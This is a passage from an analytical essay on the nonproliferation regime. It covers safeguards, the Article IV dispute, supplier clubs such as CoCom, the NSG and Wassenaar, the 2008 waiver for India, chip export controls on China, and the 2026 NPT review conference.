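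The Additional Protocol improves on the system under which inspectors missed Iraq's programme, because a government that signs it and then cheats has to hide a whole supply chain. But signing is voluntary, and governments that plan to cheat have the most reason to refuse.

### Why enrichment and reprocessing are different

Inspectors can monitor an ordinary power reactor fairly easily. Its fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies, and the low-enriched uranium in them cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are much harder to classify as civilian.

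An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, because both require raising the share of uranium-235. Most of the effort comes at the beginning. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. To go from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. Counting atoms somewhat overstates how much of the work comes early, but by the usual estimates, a country with a stock of reactor fuel and a working plant still starts with around two-thirds of the enrichment work for weapon material done.

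Reprocessing removes a different barrier, the radioactivity that makes the plutonium in spent fuel hard to steal or use. Once a plant has extracted the plutonium, perhaps to make new reactor fuel, the conversion time drops from months to weeks.

Safeguards at such plants can show that the owner has not diverted material so far, but not what the owner will do next year, and the treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice. People also learn from running a plant, which seals and cameras cannot prevent. Fischer mentions reports that Brazil, before it gave up its weapon plans, used experience from an enrichment project under safeguards to help a parallel secret programme.

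### The dispute over Article IV

Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), claims a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle" and calls any attempt to limit it a material breach of the treaty. Many countries with no interest in a bomb also defend the broad reading. The treaty already separates nuclear-weapon states from the rest, and these countries do not want a second division between states that may make fuel and states that must buy it. American officials have usually replied that the treaty grants no specific right to enrich, and that peaceful use must be consistent with the promise not to make weapons.

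The wording favours the broad reading up to a point. Article III provides for trade in equipment for "the processing, use or production of nuclear material", under safeguards, so the drafters evidently expected some non-nuclear-weapon states to own enrichment or reprocessing plants. Japan has both. But a right to build a plant does not include a right to buy one, since the treaty's promise of the "fullest possible" exchange leaves suppliers room to refuse. The right also depends on peaceful purpose, which makes Iran a poor test case for the broad reading it defends. Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60%, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Power reactors need far lower enrichment. The Security Council has separately ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

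With the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, the United States used its position as a supplier to make most buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities and get American consent before reprocessing American-supplied fuel. The Act also required the government to renegotiate nearly all its existing nuclear agreements. Other suppliers were tightening their terms around the same time. Yugoslavia, a treaty member, was getting an American reactor through the IAEA when Washington told it that the terms had to change. Fischer describes a delegation of five or six ministers and ambassadors arriving in Vienna to denounce the Americans. The head of the IAEA took up the complaint with the US vice-president, who could not change the law. Yugoslavia had a fair grievance, because the United States had added conditions on civilian technology after Yugoslavia had already promised not to build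 a bomb.

If states want their own plants because they fear losing their fuel supply, guaranteed fuel might persuade them not to build any. The 1978 Act called for talks on an international fuel authority, but the authority was never created. In the same decade the IAEA studied regional plants owned jointly by several countries, so that the partners could watch one another, but Fischer records that there were "no takers".

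The IAEA eventually got a fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium held in Kazakhstan since 2019 for states that lose their normal supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. States do not have to give up enrichment to use it. Many developing countries would have opposed the bank without that concession, but it also means that the bank can reassure only governments whose concern is fuel supply, because a government that wants prestige or the option of a bomb will still want its own enrichment plant.

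### What made separation partly workable

Civilian and military nuclear technology never came fully apart. Inspectors could still do useful work because of four features, three of them physical and one legal, and the same features are worth looking for in other technologies, including AI:

- **Scarce material.** Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The 1946 committee noted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron. It expected rich uranium deposits to be rare, and later prospectors found plenty, but enriched uranium and separated plutonium remain scarce.
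- **Few large sites.** Only a small number of plants in the world enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale, so a modest inspectorate can cover those it has a right to enter. Small secret plants are the weak point.
- **Measurable quantities.** Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and analyse its composition, so in a well-run store they can find out when some has gone.
- **An inspector with legal access.** The other three features are of little use if a government shuts the door. By June 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported, inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025, and they could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, or more than ten significant quantities.

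## Supplier clubs and the rules they set without the buyers' consent

Since 1949, groups of exporting states, or supplier clubs, have agreed among themselves what to withhold and from whom, and buyers have no say in these rules. Exporters can refuse a sale without the buyer's permission, whereas inspectors can enter a country only if its government lets them in.

### CoCom

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to limit what they sold to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Britain and France led the talks that produced the first lists of embargoed goods. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a briefing for the US Congress, notes that American officials wanted Britain and France to lead because other governments would be more likely to follow them. The committee began work in Paris in January 1950.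 It never had more than 17 members, which were most of the NATO countries plus Japan and Australia.

CoCom had no treaty and no means of enforcement. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that CoCom's founders had ever put their agreement in writing. They kept the committee's existence secret until 1953 and never published its lists. This secrecy spared European governments a public argument at home and gave Moscow less excuse to retaliate. American aid also gave European governments a reason to cooperate. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade with the East, and Congress threatened in a 1951 law to stop aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though Washington never carried out the threat.

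To sell an embargoed item, often a computer, a company needed an exception that every member approved. Members usually agreed. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Its allies noticed that it also applied for the most exceptions. French officials complained that members would block another member's sale of a new product until they could make it themselves.

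CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958. The allies agreed on a long list only while they were badly frightened. Some restricted technology still reached the Soviet bloc. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions French semiconductor technology sold to Poland, and in the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, most members saw little reason to continue, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

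CoCom was an embargo against an enemy, so nobody expected Moscow to accept it as fair. Later clubs, by contrast, claimed that their rules served everyone's security, including that of the states they refused to supply.

### India's 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured a right to inspect. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada, which had warned India three years earlier that it would not accept that reading, cut off nuclear cooperation.

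The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not much help, because India had never signed it. The Zangger Committee, a group of treaty members, had been working out which exports required safeguards under Article III, but France, a major exporter, was also outside the treaty. In 1975 seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, therefore began meeting separately in London. This group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), adopted the committee's list and added its own conditions. It had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again until March 1991, according to a fact sheet reproduced by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace archive. It now has 48 members.

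The NSG has two control lists. The trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, and gets its name because exporting them triggers safeguards. The dual-use list covers goods that also have other industrial uses, such as precision machine tools and special steels. Members agreed on it in 1992 after learning how Iraq had equipped its secret programme.

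If a company in a member state wants to sell a reactor abroad, its government is supposed to refuse a licence unless the buyer's government accepts safeguards, protects the material against theft, and promises not to pass the goods on without the same conditions. The buyer must also promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive, even one it calls peaceful, as India called its 1974 test. For a dual-use item, the government considers whether the buyer might divert it to a weapon programme or an unsafeguarded plant. It also tells other members about sales it has refused, so that another supplier does not unknowingly make the same sale.

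The rules depend on national law and goodwill. Members decide by consensus, sign no treaty and face no penalty for breaking the rules. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to the Indian reactors at Tarapur after nearly every other member had objected. Russia cited a safety exception, and the club could do nothing about it.

At first the guidelines required safeguards only on what the supplier sold. A country could buy a reactor that was inspected and still run a plutonium plant that was not. In 1992 the suppliers all agreed to sell to a country without recognized nuclear-weapon status only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. This changed nothing for buyers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had already accepted such safeguards. It did affect India, Pakistan and Israel, which had refused to join the treaty and now had to meet one of its main obligations in order to trade with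 the suppliers.

Other clubs cover neighbouring technologies:

- The Zangger Committee still interprets the treaty's export clause and keeps its own trigger list.
- The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials and equipment.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, restricts missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, along with their parts.
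- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods, including computers and chipmaking machines.

### The 2008 exemption for India

India could not meet the 1992 condition without opening its weapon programme to inspectors. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade anyway, so they had to persuade 45 suppliers to exempt India from their rule.

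Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, describes the final meeting in Vienna, which lasted 76 hours. Seven governments were still opposed at the end of the first day. India's foreign minister then restated his country's promise not to test, and resistance weakened. By the last night only Austria and Ireland were holding out, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. The remaining dispute was over whether the text should end all trade automatically if India tested again. Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao, the Chinese delegation did not attend the last day, and the German chair announced a consensus.

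The exemption, published as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), let members sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for civilian plants under safeguards. It mentions India's moratorium on nuclear testing but does not directly mention any future test. If a member believes that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the suppliers will meet and follow the ordinary guidelines, under which they can jointly cut off supply only by consensus. One supplier with a valuable contract could therefore block a joint cut-off, although any other could still stop its own sales.

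In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept safeguards and an Additional Protocol on the civilian side, follow the NSG's export rules, and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and support a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons. Much of this was already Indian policy. The most concrete concession was to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards. India chose which 14, and six of them were already under safeguards or due to be.

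In a statement carried by its embassy in Washington, India welcomed a "clean waiver". Pakistan had warned before the vote that the deal could speed up the arms race in South Asia, and afterwards it asked for the same terms. Pakistan did not get them, but China, which had joined the NSG in 2004, went on to build it two more reactors. China said an agreement made before it joined covered the reactors, but other members disputed this.

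Campaigners in treaty countries were furious about the exemption. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF, a women's peace organization, said that it violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and condemned American pressure on six objecting governments. The legal charge is doubtful, because the treaty requires safeguards on the exported goods and the exemption kept that requirement. A stronger complaint is that the exemption went against a declaration from 1995. When treaty members agreed that year to make the treaty permanent, they also declared that new nuclear supply should go only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The declaration was not legally binding, but it was part of what the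 states without nuclear weapons got for giving up their chance to let the treaty expire.

Srivastava argues that the exemption widened the regime rather than rewarding India for staying out. The treaty cannot admit India as a nuclear-weapon state and India was not going to disarm, so the practical choice was between more inspected reactors and fewer. He expected about 90% of Indian facilities to come under safeguards eventually, since India had said it would build all future power reactors on the civilian side. His case is reasonable if the only measure is how much of India's nuclear industry inspectors can see.

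But safeguards on a civilian reactor are much less useful when the same government openly runs a weapon programme and has no need to divert civilian material. Critics also pointed out that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The condition India escaped had given treaty members one of their few practical advantages. Brazil and South Africa gave up weapon programmes and accepted full inspection to get normal nuclear trade, while India got most of that trade while keeping its weapons.

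The exemption both rewarded India and widened the regime, though the reward was larger. Nobody has shown that it led any government to leave the treaty, which was the disaster some had feared. But it made the NSG's rules look negotiable for a country with a large market and powerful friends, and whatever its other effects, the group failed to apply its rules evenly.

In 2011, the suppliers withdrew part of what India had gained in 2008. The 2008 exemption had left sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology subject to two paragraphs of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The group's *The History of the NSG* records that members tightened both paragraphs in 2011. Buyers of such technology now had to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined, so India was shut out again even though its exemption had not changed. When India applied to join the group in 2016,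 China insisted that new members also belong to the treaty. Because the group decides by consensus, China's objection was enough to block India's application.

### How a club differs from a treaty

Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that agree to it, a supplier club's rules also affect states that have not agreed to them. The 1992 condition is the clearest example. India spent three years in Geneva arguing about the treaty's terms and could then refuse them, but it had no seat among the suppliers when they attached similar terms to their exports.

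Supplier clubs also offer less in return than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which at least makes vague promises to the states without weapons. Suppliers promise their customers only the chance to buy. They do give up income, as France did in 1978 when it backed out of a valuable contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. But they make such sacrifices for one another, so that no competitor takes the business.

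Supplier clubs can change their rules more easily than treaty members can amend a treaty. The NPT's cutoff date is practically impossible to amend, while the NSG changed its conditions for India twice in three years. But clubs are sometimes slow too. American law required safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities from 1978, and the other suppliers took 14 years to agree to the same requirement.

Unlike a treaty, which fails when a member cheats or leaves, a supplier club can fail even if every member follows the rules, because someone outside it learns to make the goods. CoCom had this problem with Sweden and Switzerland, which cooperated informally but unpredictably. A declassified CIA paper lists the growing number of outside suppliers among the reasons CoCom's controls loosened up to 1979. Clubs usually respond by admitting the new supplier, which brings its exports under the club's rules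 but also gives it a veto.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has objected to the clubs for decades at the treaty's review conferences. It says they obstruct the peaceful trade promised in Article IV, and that rules against proliferation should come from open negotiations among all states. China makes a similar complaint about the clubs it is not in. It belongs to the NSG, but the missile regime did not admit it when it applied in 2004. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that "certain countries" want to turn existing regimes into "a new COCOM". China has since taken the argument to the UN General Assembly.

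The suppliers reply that no state is owed a sale, and Article IV does leave each of them room to refuse. That argument is good for one seller acting alone but less convincing when nearly all the sellers agree to refuse together, because the buyer then has no one else to buy from and the refusal has much the same effect as a prohibition. Suppliers that use this power owe buyers at least a published standard that is the same for everyone and that buyers have some way to meet. The 1992 rule, which any country could satisfy by accepting inspections, came close to this until India obtained the trade without accepting them.

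### Wassenaar and the chipmaking machines

Wassenaar was the natural place to agree on controls for chips, since its lists already covered them. But its founders had designed it differently from CoCom, so members cannot veto each other's sales, the arrangement names no target country, and Russia has belonged from the start.

Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list requires the agreement of all 42 members and can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *EU updates dual-use control list*. The other members cannot expel Russia because they have no procedure for it, and creating one would need Russia's vote. Even without Russia, a rule aimed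 at China would have fit poorly in an arrangement that promises not to be "directed against any state or group of states".

Instead, the United States acted alone in October 2022, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* says Washington didn't wait because Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could and because it wanted to show its allies that it would bear the costs first. The risk was that Dutch or Japanese firms would take over the lost business, in which case the United States would have hurt its own industry and gained almost nothing. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

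Washington also wanted to stop sales to China of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. American firms did not make them, and in 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99% of the world market for the main types. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government had refused to license their export to China since 2019. The open question was whether to restrict the next best kind, immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which can also make advanced chips, though less efficiently.

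In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding. They did not publish it, and neither ally openly admitted coordinating with Washington, because both feared Chinese retaliation. CoCom's members had kept quiet for much the same reason. MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* reports that some officials and business leaders in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and hurting Japanese firms that relied on Chinese customers.

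The two countries then wrote rules that looked different. Japan added 23 items to its control list from July 2023 and required individual permission for sales outside 42 friendly countries and territories. China was not among the 42, and its commerce ministry called the rules an "abuse" of export controls, according to TechNode's *Japan's chip export restrictions to take effect in July* (2023). The Dutch rule, in force from September, named no favoured group. Exporters of the listed machines need a licence, and officials judge each application on security grounds, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), which describes the rule as "country-neutral".

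The Dutch rule does not discriminate on paper, but whether it does in practice depends on how officials treat Chinese applications. CSIS noted that the Netherlands could switch from judging cases individually to presuming refusal without announcing it. Neutral wording may cause less diplomatic friction, but it makes it harder than Japan's list does to check whether officials apply the rule evenly.

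Other governments, including France, Britain and Canada in 2024, soon wrote their own controls outside Wassenaar. In September 2024 the United States offered to waive some of its licence requirements for countries with equivalent rules, and 11 countries qualified for at least some items. This amounts to a supplier club without meetings, which countries join by adopting the same rules and in which Russia has no vote. The European Union's 2025 control list also included items that Russia had blocked but EU governments supported.

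A small group can act quickly if it contains nearly everyone who makes the product. It also depends heavily on each member's consent, and by 2026 the Dutch were close to withdrawing theirs. In April US senators introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones or face US restrictions on their companies. The bill would also cover servicing of immersion machines that China already has. The Netherlands was still willing to cooperate. In June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that it lobbied Washington against the bill, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

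The Dutch object, much as buyers always have, that another country's legislature should not decide what they may trade. On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that a week earlier his trade minister had told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the rest of the European Union.

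## How well the nuclear divide has held since 1970

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Six of them (the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus Israel) probably had theirs before the treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. In the 56 years since, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons and kept them. South Africa also built some but later dismantled them. Kennedy had imagined as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, credits the treaty and the rules around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers.

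Almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) counts 191 parties, while *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) gives 190. The difference is probably North Korea, which says it has left, though the other parties have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

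### Cheating and withdrawal

The IAEA's governing board has formally found six treaty members in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. Romania's breach was small, and its new government reported it after communism fell. Routine inspections missed secret nuclear work in three of the other countries. That work came to light through a war in Iraq, a negotiated confession in Libya and an Israeli air strike in Syria.

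In North Korea, inspectors did catch a discrepancy. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a little plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

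That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice period a decade earlier. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, so the withdrawal itself brought little penalty.

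CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country other than North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim slightly overstates the treaty's success, because US intelligence agencies judged in the mid-1990s that North Korea had already made one or two weapons, years before it withdrew.

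### Countries that turned back

Many other countries have worked towards nuclear weapons, built them or inherited them, but ended up without them. They include Sweden, Brazil and the seven countries below.

| Country | How far it got | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ordered a French plant to separate plutonium | Cancelled the order in 1976 under American pressure |
| Taiwan | Ran a research reactor and secret plutonium work | Stopped in 1977, and again in 1988, under American pressure |
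| South Africa | Built six bombs | Dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 |
| Libya | Bought centrifuges and a bomb design on the black market | Gave them up in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States |
| Ukraine | Inherited about 1,900 Soviet long-range warheads | Sent the last to Russia in 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | Inherited about 1,400 | Sent the last to Russia in 1995 |
| Belarus | Inherited 81 long-range missiles | Sent the last to Russia in 1996 |

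Taiwan and Libya both sought nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty. The decisive pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop came from the United States, which could withdraw its protection. South Africa ended its weapons program when Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading and white rule was about to end. Historians still argue over which of these mattered most.

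The treaty had a clearer effect on the three former Soviet republics. They had never controlled the launch codes, but Ukraine in particular might have tried to keep the warheads. The treaty's 1967 cutoff prevented any new country from joining as a nuclear-weapon state, so Washington and Moscow could both ask the three to join without weapons and did not have to invent a special status for them. Ukraine got reactor fuel and money, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders.

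Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In Libya, NATO air power helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his nuclear weapons programme. Nobody can show that a few nuclear weapons would have protected either government, but any leader whom foreign powers now ask to disarm will know about both cases.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

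Costa Rica would have no nuclear weapons even without the treaty. Counting every such member as a success makes the treaty look far more effective than it is. This is a selection problem, because states that did not want the bomb were more willing to sign.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes several kinds of NPT members. Some never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, or for help with civilian technology, and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In others, new leaders regretted an earlier government's signature but feared the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrains only members that have some interest in a bomb, and outsiders cannot reliably identify them because governments that want a bomb have every reason to hide it.

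Researchers cannot assign treaty membership at random, so they have compared members with non-members and reached different conclusions. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used a statistical model to estimate, among other things, how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then matched members with non-members that looked much alike in the model, so that a reluctant signatory would be compared with a similar country that had stayed out. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

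CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But a government's secret wish for the bomb is one such factor, and its effect could well be large. Few countries have ever run a weapon programme, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so moving a few dates can change the results. The study is good evidence that the treaty had some effect, but weaker evidence that it cut the risk to a sixth.

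### American threats and superpower collusion

Even if treaty membership did make countries more restrained, it may have done so through the fear of being punished for violations. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that much of the restraint came from American threats. US laws of 1976 and 1977 threatened to cut off aid to countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology without meeting the laws' conditions. Using a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way but did deter countries from starting one.

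This is also a selection problem, but it makes sanctions look less effective than they are. A government that depends on the United States and takes the threat of sanctions seriously never starts a weapons program, so nobody records a success. The governments that do start one are mostly those with little to lose, and sanctions then fail against them publicly.

The drop in new nuclear weapon programmes fits the timing of US sanctions policy. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. The timing alone doesn't show that sanctions caused the drop, because treaty membership was also growing in the 1970s. But Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), found that the states most dependent on the United States became less likely to seek the bomb after the policy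 began. According to his case study of Taiwan, the threat of sanctions can also stop an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk.

The United States did not always carry out its threats. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help, and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of its objections to Pakistan's bomb programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes him in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists. Other research in the forum describes how American officials, having failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested.

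Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, compare the regime to a cartel run by the United States and the Soviet Union. A superpower that restrained its allies while the other armed its own would have lost ground, so each had reason to police its own side only if the other did too. Policing is demanding, and the superpowers could sustain it only if most states complied voluntarily. The treaty's promises helped to secure that compliance. A state also gives up the bomb more readily when it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting it.

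Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against the superpowers' reactions in a set of cases where states failed to join or comply with the treaty. The reactions fitted their predictions, and they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the forum, accepts that the superpowers cooperated but disputes the reason. Coe and Vaynman trace the cooperation to the trouble that France and China caused inside the two alliances after getting the bomb. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the new balance between the American and Soviet arsenals.

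In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that countries closely tied to the American-led order tended to join nonproliferation agreements with little persuasion, while others needed high-level diplomacy, rewards or threats. If she is right, many members were not low-risk countries that joined willingly, which weakens the sceptics' objection to Fuhrmann and Lupu. But it also raises another problem for Fuhrmann and Lupu, because the pressure that made a government sign could also have kept it from building a bomb, with or without the treaty.

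### What weaker American protection would do

Other explanations for why so few states built the bomb lead to different forecasts of what will happen if the United States becomes less willing to defend its allies.

If alliances were the main reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons, the allies closest to a nuclear-armed enemy should be the first to seek their own when those alliances weaken, above all South Korea, Japan and Poland. Brands asks how much of the reassurance in such places came from the American promise to defend them and how much from the American troops stationed there. If the troops mattered more, withdrawing them would do more damage than a careless speech that cast doubt on the promise.

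The coercion theory also predicts less restraint among allies that doubt American protection, because a threat to end that protection would have little effect. Its predictions differ for countries that the United States does not defend but that need American markets and banks. These countries should stay restrained as long as Washington is still willing to punish them.

Cost can hardly be what keeps Japan and Germany from building nuclear weapons, since Pakistan and North Korea are both poor and both built them. If cost were the reason, an American president's statements would have little effect on whether Japan or Germany built weapons, because those statements don't change the cost of an enrichment plant.

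The political scientist Etel Solingen has argued that domestic politics shapes whether a country seeks nuclear weapons. In her account, leaders whose power rests on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would drive both away, while inward-looking governments have less to lose. If she is right, a trading country would stay non-nuclear even without American troops, unless trade broke down.

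If norms are the main restraint, most governments should refrain from building nuclear weapons for some time even without protection, because they have come to see them as illegitimate. South Korea fits this view poorly. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

Fewer countries started nuclear weapons programmes after the late 1970s. This fits coercion better than alliances or cost, because most alliances were already decades old and the technology was getting easier. It also fits a norm that grew with the treaty. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that each factor behind the success of American nonproliferation policy is declining, and that the United States will have to "pay more" for the deals it still makes. If American power has held the divide in place, as the evidence suggests, its decline is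 a reason to worry that the divide will weaken.

### The 1995 extension and its price

The treaty's first 25-year term ran out in 1995. At the extension conference in New York that April and May, the United States wanted to make the treaty permanent. Indonesia and some other non-aligned states preferred renewable 25-year terms, so that the nuclear powers would have to show progress on disarmament before each renewal.

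More than 100 governments backed a Canadian proposal to make the treaty permanent, enough to win a vote. But winning that way would have bound a large minority forever to a decision it had opposed. The supporters bargained instead, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

In exchange, the states without weapons got a statement of principles that promised a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and steady efforts to reduce arsenals. The parties also agreed to strengthen the reviews held every five years. Arab governments disliked accepting permanent limits while Israel stayed outside the treaty with a nuclear arsenal, so the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

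The nuclear powers have delivered only some of this. The test ban opened for signature on time but is still not in force. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine holdouts, including the United States, Russia and China. The fissile material talks have never begun. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly through American and Russian cuts. But New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. An Iraqi delegate speaking for the Arab states at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference complained that there had been no progress on the Middle East resolution, according to a United Nations record.

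The states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of letting the treaty lapse, and they have no comparable way to enforce the promises they received in return.

### Three conferences without agreement

The 2015 review conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone. The 2022 review conference also failed, after Russia objected to the draft's references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, which Russian troops occupied. Many governments disliked the draft but were ready to accept it. According to LCNP (2022), a lawyers' group that favours disarmament, China had already kept the draft from including a moratorium on making fissile material for weapons.

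The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text to a decision, so neither government had to block it publicly. The United States then proposed adopting only the part on improving the reviews. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked that proposal.

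Iran was the immediate obstacle, but as Wan points out, blaming it alone hides the draft's faults. The text had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. It still mentioned the disarmament duty in Article VI, and most states had defeated an American attempt to remove support for the test ban. But according to the United Nations, the drafters had removed or weakened language on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. They had also removed all mention of North Korea. Under the draft, the nuclear powers would hold "constructive dialogue" instead of negotiations.

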